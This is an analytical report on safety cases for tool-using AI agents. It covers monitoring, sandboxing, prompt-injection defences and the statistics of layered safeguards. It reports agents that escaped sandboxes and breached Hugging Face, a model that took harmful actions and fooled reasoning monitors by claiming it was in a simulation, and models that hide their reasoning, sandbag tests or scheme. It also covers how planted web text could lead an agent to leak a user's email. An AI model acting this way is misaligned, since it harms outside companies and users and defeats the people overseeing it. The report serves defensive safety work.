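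OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that staff would have had ample time to intervene, but they would still have had to act on the alert, and OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings. OpenAI also ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. The September incident is better evidence because the system had to detect an event nobody had seen before, although the model had already reached the internet when the alert came.

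Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitors accepted this too. OpenAI worries that training could make this problem worse. If a model lost reward whenever a monitor caught it, it might learn to hide its reasoning instead of behaving better. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training run, but this means a model may still earn a reward for a run in which it cheated.

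### How far the cases apply to released products

The most serious incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into another company, because the developers or testers had told the models to attack something, removed safeguards that customers' agents have, and in some cases set tasks with no permitted solution. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It tested its product safeguards on the three July incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

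Newer models also did better in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real target, but it is still too high to dismiss.

The milder cases apply more readily to customers' everyday use of agents. Nobody had asked Haiku 4.5 to attack anything when it submitted that form, and OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox while working on an ordinary research problem. Customers give agents this kind of work every day. A customer's agent that meets a paywall or an expired login is in much the same position, and it may hold the customer's passwords. The risk to customers was one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

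Products can't rely on the developers' strongest remedy, working offline, because an agent that books tables or answers email needs live services. Monitoring is also weaker outside OpenAI. The company has adapted its monitoring system for some customers of its most capable models, and where the system supports intervention, it can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. But it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, partly for privacy reasons, so the user or the customer's security team has to decide whether the agent has gone too far.

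## How a safety case for a tool-using agent is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer deciding whether to release an agent can use one to connect separate results, such as a score on prompt injection tests, a monitor's recall and a list of patched sandbox bugs, none of which shows on its own that the agent is safe enough.

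Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they were first formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They later spread to aviation, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Regulations from 1992 require operators of offshore oil and gas installations in Britain to produce them.

The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its design meets that goal. This suits AI agents because there are no agreed detailed rules yet for building a safe one. The drawback is that the company making the argument usually wants it to succeed. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written only to justify a decision already made.

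### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that a coding agent can work on a customer's private project without leaking it. The agent runs commands in a sandbox with the network off, as Codex does by default. The table shows a simplified safety case for this agent.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When the agent works offline on a project, its commands cannot send the project's files to a stranger |
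| Sub-claims | The sandbox blocks every outgoing channel; the agent cannot loosen the sandbox; the agent leaves nothing behind that could send the files later |
| Argument | Files can leave either during the session or after it, and the sub-claims cover both periods |
| Evidence | Failed attempts by testers to get data out, a review of the firewall rules, a search for programs the agent has altered |
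| Assumptions | The sandbox is running, and the user has not turned on the network |

The top claim is deliberately limited to commands, so if the user adds a connector that can send email, the developer needs a new claim and new evidence.

Several failures described earlier would undermine this case. The name-lookup leak in ChatGPT would disprove the first sub-claim, since data could leave through an unblocked channel. An agent that altered a code-formatting program, which the user later ran outside the sandbox, would disprove the third. If the sandbox failed to start and the agent ran anyway, an assumption would be false, so the conclusion would not follow even if all the evidence were accurate.

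The argument connecting evidence to a claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a safety case template from the UK AI Security Institute in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no such argument. In the coding example, 500 failed attempts to get data out support the claim only if real attackers are unlikely to do better than the testers. The developer has to give a reason to believe that, which a reviewer can then challenge.

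An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. OpenAI told customers in 2025 that ChatGPT agent's overall risk profile was higher, but a safety case would also have had to state what risk remained and why it was acceptable.

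### Inability, control and trust

Interest in safety cases for advanced AI grew quickly in 2024, after early papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research area that year and built on Clymer's work in its own templates. The arguments in this work are mainly of three kinds:

- An inability argument holds that the model cannot do the harm, even if it tries or a user asks it to.
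- A control argument holds that the safeguards would stop the harm even if the model tried to cause it.
- A trust argument holds that the model could do the harm but can be relied on not to try.

The institute has published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control argument. A developer may need more than one kind of argument. For example, it might argue that an agent cannot design a new pathogen, and that the developer's monitors would stop the agent from emailing a client list to a stranger.

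Inability is the simplest safety argument to make, because the developer can give the model dangerous tasks and record its failures. But this stops working once the model starts to succeed. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety case components for a hypothetical model whose developers can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. Such a model might also "sandbag" capability tests, which means doing badly on purpose, so its failures would be poor evidence of inability. It might undermine the monitors too, in which case a lack of alerts would be poor evidence of good behaviour.

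*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example of a trust argument in more mathematical form. In debate training, copies of a model argue about the answer to a question, and a judge rewards the more convincing side. The hope is that honest answers are easier to defend. The developer has to support four claims:

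1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, as training continues, the share of mistakes does not drift above a limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome if its share of mistakes stays below ε.

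The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough during training. If they often prefer a persuasive wrong answer, the system can reach the equilibrium and still be dishonest.

Tools make the fourth claim harder to support. If a chatbot gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, a person can often catch the mistake before acting on it. An agent with the same error rate at each step of a 200-step task has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. Most would probably be harmless, but one might delete a folder or send a private file to the wrong person. The developer therefore has to limit the harm from a single step as well as the number of mistakes.

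### Why tools weaken an inability argument

A model's ability to cause harm depends partly on its tools. In SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent did better than o3 mainly on questions that required a thorough literature search. Showing that a model is harmless without a browser is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless with one.

OpenAI described its capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting, longer runs or different supporting software might bring out abilities that the tests missed. An inability argument needs an upper bound. The developer can narrow the gap by working to get the model's best performance in tests, but it can't test every combination of tools that users might later connect.

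In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of ChatGPT agent, the company simulated the network of a small online retailer, and the model had to break in and steal sensitive data from cloud storage. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three conditions. ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all failed both without help and with a rough plan of the attack. When OpenAI gave them part of the code for a solution, all three succeeded with high accuracy.

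The failures without help are fairly good evidence that these models could not carry out such an attack from start to finish. But 30 failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. The models' success also depended on what information they had, which a browser can supply, and OpenAI ran these tests with browsing turned off. A complete solution was unlikely to be online because OpenAI had designed the network itself, but working attack code for many known flaws in real software is public.

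OpenAI had a good reason to turn browsing off, because a model that finds the answer to a test question online can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. This matters to a researcher comparing the reasoning of two models. But a safety case for a product has to cover what the agent can do with its tools, and an attack does the same harm whether the agent copied it or invented it. A developer therefore needs to test the agent both with and without browsing. The tests with browsing need targets whose solutions are not online, unless a real attacker could find them there too.

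OpenAI effectively gave up the inability argument for biological risk when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability, so it had to argue that its safeguards would be enough.

### The ChatGPT agent system card as a partial safety case

The part on biological risk in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent has most of the structure of a safety case, though OpenAI did not call the card one. That part is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains more detail, including information that could help attackers.

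The argument starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how. Here, that is OpenAI's analysis of how a novice or an expert might turn a known virus into a weapon. OpenAI counted a step as critical only if an attacker who failed at it would give up or lose a lot of time, different types of attacker would commonly have to take it, and AI would play a central part in completing it. OpenAI used these steps to decide where to concentrate its safeguards, since blocking one can stop a whole plan.

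OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis depended on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. It planned to revisit them if relations between countries worsened, if unexpectedly capable models became available to the public, or if outside laboratories and suppliers of synthetic DNA changed. Any of these changes could invalidate the argument even if ChatGPT agent stayed the same.

The company then made three claims about its safeguards.

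| Claim | Published evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in the threat model | Tests of the model's refusals and of both monitors; attacks by expert testers and outside organisations | Someone may find a new universal jailbreak |
| Enforcement: if dangerous help does reach a user, OpenAI will detect it and respond before severe harm occurs | A trial in which staff banned every active tester over two days | Testers were much easier to spot than a patient attacker |
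| Access control: further security measures reduce the risk that someone steals a version of the model without its refusals | A description of the security measures and teams | OpenAI published no test results for them |

The access-control claim is necessary because the other two cover only people who use the agent through OpenAI. A thief who copied the unrestricted research version could run it elsewhere, without monitors or account bans.

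Each claim needs its own tests, and OpenAI tested robustness the most. It tested the model's training with difficult prompts that resembled real traffic, and the model responded safely to 96.9% of them, compared with 90.5% for o4-mini. The model did worse on prompts from expert testers. Monitors had to handle the unsafe responses that training didn't prevent. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the monitors together caught about 80% of dangerous material.

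OpenAI worded the robustness claim too strongly for this evidence. It said that users "cannot" cause severe harm by the routes it had studied, but later in the same document acknowledged that an unknown universal jailbreak might exist. Its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is easier to defend.

The enforcement claim is meant to hold when the robustness claim fails, so the two should not fail for the same reason. But OpenAI used the same classification of dangerous biology to block answers and to identify suspicious accounts. If an attacker disguises a request well enough that the monitor misjudges it, the search for suspicious accounts may miss it too. Human reviewers can help only if the account is flagged to them. The enforcement trial did not test whether such an account would be flagged, because the testers' traffic went straight to the enforcement team.

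OpenAI also listed remaining risks and explained why it accepted them. One was that experts disagree about where to draw the line between helpful and dangerous biology. OpenAI accepted this because its rules were more likely to block too much than too little. Another risk applies particularly to agents, which show users some of their work as they go. A user might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI expected these glimpses to contain too little detail to be useful, but it cited no test of this.

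The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the internal report and found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe biological harm. This review strengthens the argument, although the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders and outsiders can read only the summary.

The system card contains no equivalent argument for users' private data. OpenAI described the danger of prompt injection, listed its safeguards and published test scores. It did not profile the likely attackers, say what they could not do or conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable.

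A safety case might have included the claim that an attacker who plants text on a public web page cannot obtain a user's emails without the user's approval. The model alone could not have supported this claim, since it failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch data. The claim would have depended mostly on the monitors and confirmations, and writing it down would have made it obvious that OpenAI had published no figures on how many attacks those stopped.

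### OpenAI's proposal for training

The biology argument supported a decision to release a product. But a model can do serious damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level of capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

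OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities appear in complex ways as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

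The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main measures:

- For alignment training, developers should use both AI agents and people to clean up training data, and adjust the automated graders so that they penalise cheating. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress.
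- For containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and networks, using saved versions of the model in training. They should also attack every service the model could touch, such as a store of cached web pages.
- For monitoring, a live system should catch as many harmful actions as possible. It should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Some of these measures protect the evidence. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its alignment scores are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders never be given the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. If developers store the agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, investigators can trust them later.

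Using the model in training to attack a sandbox is dangerous because the model escapes if the attack succeeds. OpenAI therefore makes these tests conditional on a separate safety analysis.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the proposal would also require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a run. Staff would hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. After a serious incident, the developer would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

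Mowshowitz thought the full list would be a great improvement, but not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced AI. He was wary of its reliance on listing risks, presumably because a developer cannot list a danger that nobody has thought of. He also wanted attempts to count as incidents even when a safeguard stopped them. This would be easy to do and would provide useful evidence. For example, the scanner that stopped OpenAI's long-running model from obtaining private solutions prevented any harm, but the attempt clearly showed that the model was not ready for wider access.

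Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise the number of incidents. He thinks a company should train models this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz replied that some damage could be acceptable if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it might be unlimited.

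They disagree about what the top claim should be. British regulation would generally support Mowshowitz, since the "reasonably practicable" standard allows some residual risk. But a nuclear operator accepts that risk under a regulator's supervision. The companies whose systems OpenAI's agents entered had no say in how much risk to accept, which is a good reason to hold OpenAI to a stricter standard for harm to outsiders than for harm to its own systems.

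The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. This makes the argument much simpler, because OpenAI can train a model offline, while the developer of a released agent must argue that attackers cannot exploit the agent's live connections.

### How the argument changes from training to release

OpenAI addressed the later stages in its November 2026 post on managing frontier AI risk. It groups its safeguards into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocks on harmful actions, and monitoring. It relies on different layers at each stage of development and release.

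| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever the product allows, including users' own computers with Codex | Alignment and system-level safeguards |

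According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, OpenAI is particularly concerned during internal use that a model might get around security limits or send sensitive data to an unauthorised destination. These are also among the main dangers for a customer who connects an agent to a mailbox, so internal use gives the developer some relevant evidence before release. But employees of an AI company are not typical users, and attackers have less opportunity to study an agent that only employees can use.

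During research, the safety case is mainly a control argument. OpenAI does not yet trust the model, so it limits what the model can reach. It uses sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. After release, when the most people are exposed to the model, the safety case relies more on trusting it to behave well.

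Evidence of good behaviour is hard to get. Tests can show that a model behaved well in the situations its developers tried, but Anthropic's reruns of its July incidents showed how much small changes in the evidence a model sees can change its behaviour. A developer should therefore keep as many control measures as the product allows, even when the model's alignment scores are excellent.

Monitoring supports the safety case at every stage, but only if the monitor can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, so it can test whether a model is monitorable instead of assuming so.

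The company also needs to be able to act on an alert. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room", which can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of the command. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so each research project does not have to build its own off switch. In an incident like the one in September, most of the delay would therefore come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

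OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, and that its new requirements slow the release of models. It had also arranged for outsiders to examine some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
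- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

Depending on the assessment, the assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to the monitoring systems. This is much better than a review by OpenAI's leaders alone, because a safety case is most useful when someone with no stake in the release looks for its weak points. However, the four assignments mainly concern the model's own behavior, and ITPro does not describe any that test how well a customer's mailbox is protected against planted instructions.

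### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the method. Researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, but that reasoning fails if the AI version leaves out what made them work there.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They think many of these cases amount to saying that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

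One example of a safety case is an argument that a model will not have a catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: deceptive behaviour by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the argument is divided into measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might first consider what dangerous material is in the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the risk that remains.

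The comparison with aircraft is useful but has limits. Developers of large language models have to rely more on testing the finished system, because nobody can yet explain a model's behaviour the way engineers can often explain why an engine part will survive a given load. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative engineering methods may not work for such models.

OpenAI's proposals from late 2026 partly answer the complaint, since they cover training and require a review at each stage. But the September guidelines treat training separately, and Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument, because decisions at one stage affect the next. Still, a separate case for training can stop a dangerous run before there is a product to assess. The developer should then include its findings in the arguments for later stages. If a model learned to cheat during training, for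 example, the argument for giving it access to customers' accounts should include that record.

Other critics doubt the method itself. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. One reason to agree is that people asked to argue for a conclusion tend to look for support and overlook problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This is good practice, but it doesn't remove the incentive to overlook problems, so the pre-mortems and outside assessors in OpenAI's plans matter more than the document's format.

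Bowen and colleagues also objected that testing can stop once a developer has presented one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading, because military safety reviews continue until a system goes out of service. Agents need the same continuing review, because a new connector can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which harms count. Clymer and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The same flaw in a model's goals may cause a minor nuisance in one setting and a disaster in another, and it is unclear whether developers should record it as a hazard only once the expected damage reaches that threshold. OpenAI's framework has the same difficulty with agents. The theft of one user's emails through a planted instruction is far below the level of severe harm, but the same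 weakness could let an attacker take over an agent with access to a hospital's or a power company's systems. A developer that recorded the smaller thefts as hazards from the start would be more likely to fix the weakness before it reached such a customer.

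## A worked safety case for an agent with email, browser and terminal

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent did not make a full argument about users' private data. The small safety case below illustrates what one might look like. It covers an agent much like ChatGPT agent at launch, which reads the user's mail through a read-only connector, browses the live web, and has a terminal that can only download images and certain datasets. The test scores are OpenAI's, and the other figures are assumptions.

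The top claim is:

> Text planted on a web page will cause a user's private email to reach an outsider in at most one session in a million.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also builds its argument around a stated limit, but that limit applies to total expected harm. A per-session limit lets the number of thefts grow with the number of users, so a developer expecting rapid growth should probably limit the total as well.

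If one session in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, as in the earlier illustration, a million sessions contain 100 attacks. At most one can be allowed to succeed, so the safeguards together have to stop 99% of attacks. If attacks became ten times as common, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9%.

### The four sub-claims

| Sub-claim | Published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually resists planted instructions | It resisted 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the data first | The number of scenarios, and results against attackers who adapt |
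| Monitors catch most of what the model misses | OpenAI states that it uses several monitors and filters | Any miss rate |
| The terminal cannot send data out | A description of the limits on its requests | Results of attempts to get around the limits |
| Sending a message needs the user's approval | The agent asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages | The rate when an attacker has misled the agent, and how often users approve a bad message |

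The 67% score fits this safety case better than OpenAI's other injection results because the attacker in the top claim also needs the agent to fetch something. A success rate for attacks on the whole agent, with every safeguard on, would fit even better, but OpenAI did not publish one.

Tests of the terminal need to cover more than its web traffic. The experiments in *Silent Egress* covered web requests but not name lookups or timing, in which a program signals information through the delays between its actions. A developer who used the same method would miss the kind of leak that Check Point found in ChatGPT.

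Even if all four sub-claims were true, the top claim would not follow, because the browser can send data out in a web address. The argument therefore needs a fifth part, which assumes that the browser opens only addresses already in a public index, as in OpenAI's later link check, and that the agent needs approval to submit a form. ChatGPT agent's browser could visit most websites at launch, so a safety case for the real product would have a serious gap here.

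If that assumption holds, private email can leave only in a message or form that the user approves. An attack has to get past the model, the monitors and the user.

### When two layers miss the same attack

Developers often recommend several layers of defence without working out how much each one adds, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

In this case, 33% of the hardest published attacks succeed against the model. If we assume that the monitors miss 20% of the same attacks and fail independently of the model, then 0.33 × 0.20 = 6.6% of the attacks get past both.

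But the monitors' 20% miss rate covers all attacks, including those the model would have resisted anyway. Out of 100 attacks, the model yields to 33 and the monitors miss 20. If all 20 are among the 33, the monitors catch only 13 of the attacks the model yields to, and 20 get through. That is about three times as many as if the two failures were independent. The overlap could also be smaller than independence would give, but a developer can't rely on that.

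Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between:

> share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. With rates of 33% and 20%, every 0.1 of correlation adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance that both failures happen. The highest possible correlation is about 0.71, which brings that chance to 20%.

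*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often pairs of safeguards missed the same actions in a set of 560 dangerous agent actions. A set of fixed rules that matched patterns in the action's text missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But when two language models each missed 10.5%, both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

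Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 between language-model judges when a referral to a human counted as a miss. At that correlation, about 15% of attacks in the worked case would get past both layers. The comparison is loose because Yang tested checks on proposed actions, and no attacker adapted to them. Still, an agent and a monitor that are both built on language models are probably more like two judges than like a judge and a fixed rule.

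One reason is that some planted instructions look just like a colleague's request, so the model and the monitor may both accept them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem among human programmers. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also adopt the agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's monitors did when Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation. An attacker who can test privately will keep only the wordings that get past both the model and the monitor.

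A developer can avoid guessing the correlation by testing the monitors only on attacks that have already fooled the model. If the monitors miss 20% of those attacks, 6.6% is correct without assuming independence. Testing the complete agent is better still, because one safeguard can change the input the next one receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the combined strength of a set of jailbreak defences by testing each one separately, the estimate was too high in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

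The developer also has to avoid counting the user's approval twice. A monitor may refer a doubtful action to the user instead of blocking it. One of the judges in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% if they did not. If the developer counts a referral as a catch by the monitors, it can't also count the user's approval as a separate layer against that attack.

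Between 6.6 and 20 of the 100 attacks therefore reach the user, and at most one can be allowed to succeed. The approval step has to stop about 85% of them if the earlier failures are independent, and 95% if they overlap completely. OpenAI's 99.9% score is good evidence that the agent asks for approval, but it doesn't measure how often users refuse. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. A stranger's address on an email should be easier to spot than a dangerous command, but the top claim remains unproven without a measured refusal rate.

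### From test attacks to ordinary use

The 33% comes from a challenge set of difficult attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary sessions, or even against ordinary attacks.

The result depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Suppose only one attack in ten is as hard as those in the test, and the model yields to 0.5% of the others, as in OpenAI's easiest test. It would yield to 3.75% of all attacks. If the monitors miss 20% of attacks, independently of the model's failures, 0.75% get through, which meets the 1% target before the user does anything. If the two kinds of failure overlap as much as possible, about 2.5% get through, which misses the target. The developer would need to know both the mix and the overlap, but OpenAI has not published either figure.

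The mix of attacks will probably also change, because attackers will abandon the easy ones once those stop working. Even within a challenge set, small choices such as wording affect the result. *The Framing Gap* (2026), which tested whether planted text could make agents reveal a secret, cautions that its pooled success rates are "properties of the wordings we chose".

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for applying a test result to deployment. The test must be large enough, its inputs must represent real use, and good performance must extend beyond the examples tested. A challenge set is usually deliberately unrepresentative of real use. This can make it a cautious test, but only if its attacks are at least as good as real ones. Clymer and colleagues make this an explicit sub-claim of their own safety case, requiring testers to be more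 competent on average than the attackers they stand in for.

A developer therefore needs to test the agent with hard attacks to find out what a determined attacker could do, and to sample ordinary sessions to estimate how often users meet attacks and how often the monitors interrupt harmless work.

### What clean tests prove

ChatGPT agent passed all eight of OpenAI's manual tests for accidentally sharing private data. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of eight passes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

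> 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, gives the general formula as 1 − δ^(1/N), where N is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, it gives these results:

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
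| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The worked case needs the 1% bound, so the developer would have to run 299 attacks on the complete agent without a theft. Kaur gets the same number for a 1% harm rate. If one attack succeeded, the developer would need 473 attacks in total to support the same bound.

These are minimum numbers, and an agent that meets the target may still not pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of passing has to build a much safer agent than the target requires, or plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

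The bound also becomes unreliable if developers check the results after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good, because each check is another chance to get a favourable result by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Their bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. Developers can often fix a way of leaking email once they know about it, so it helps to bound the chance of encountering one they haven't found.

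The method assumes that the tests come from the same mix of tasks as real use, or that the developer knows how the two differ. This assumption is reasonable for accidental leaks but poor for prompt injection, because attackers change the mix on purpose. The 299 attacks would also be a poor match for real use if they were all variations on a few old tricks.

### How doubts about the sub-claims add up

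A reviewer also has to judge how likely the argument is to be right. In the worked case, the four sub-claims and the assumption about the browser must all hold. If the reviewer is 90% sure of each of these five parts and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole argument is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Without assuming independence, the reviewer can add up the five 10% doubts and conclude that confidence is at least 50%. To reach 95% overall, the reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of every part.

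Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. With seven components, each needed about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. They expect this to be very hard, especially for claims about future events. A complete safety case has many more components.

Adding a monitor can reduce thefts, but it also gives the reviewer one more claim to doubt. A careful developer who divides an argument into many small steps may therefore get a lower confidence score than one who glosses over them. Barrett and colleagues recognise this problem. It makes the score more useful for finding weak parts of an argument than for deciding on release. The monitors are the weakest part of the worked case because their 20% miss rate is only an assumption.

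They also use a stricter rule for defeaters, safety engineers' term for specific doubts that could undermine a claim. Until the developer resolves a defeater, the claim in doubt and every claim above it count as unsupported, however high the other scores are.

### Adding an upload tool

Suppose the developer now lets the terminal upload files, so the agent can share the slides it makes. The model and the monitors stay the same.

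The sub-claim that the terminal cannot send data out is now false. The sub-claim about messages is still true, but an upload isn't a message, so the agent can send data out without asking. A planted instruction could make it copy the user's emails into a file and upload the file to an attacker's server. Only the model and the monitors could stop this. Between 6.6 and 20 in 100 of the hardest attacks would succeed, but the top claim allows only one in 100. An upload can also carry a whole mailbox at once, so the developer might want to lower the tolerable rate.

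*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a method that marks each part of a safety case as "revise", "recheck" or "reuse" after a change. Applied to this case, the labels might be:

| Part of the case | Label | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Revise | Write a new claim about where uploads can go, and test it |
| Approval | Revise | Extend it to uploads, and test whether users notice a wrong file or destination |
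| Model | Recheck | Repeat the injection tests with the upload tool available |
| Monitors | Recheck | Test them on uploads, including compressed and encrypted files |
| Browser | Reuse | Confirm that its limits have not changed |

The model needs new tests because the old scores measured its behavior with different tools. With the new tools, it may treat uploading a file as a routine part of the job, and it may be easier to fool.

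Evidence that has gone out of date in this way is easy to overlook. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose recording the version of everything that went into each piece of evidence, so that software can flag results based on an old version. Their example is a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles. For an agent, the record would include the model, the monitors, the developer's instructions and the list of tools. When the upload tool was added to that list, the software would flag the 67% score. They had not yet tried the method in practice, and it can detect only the changes that someone records.

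The developer could restore the argument in several ways. The simplest is to require users to approve every upload after seeing the file and destination on screen. Uploads would then have the same three layers of protection as messages, but the approval step would depend on users checking a file that may contain hundreds of emails.

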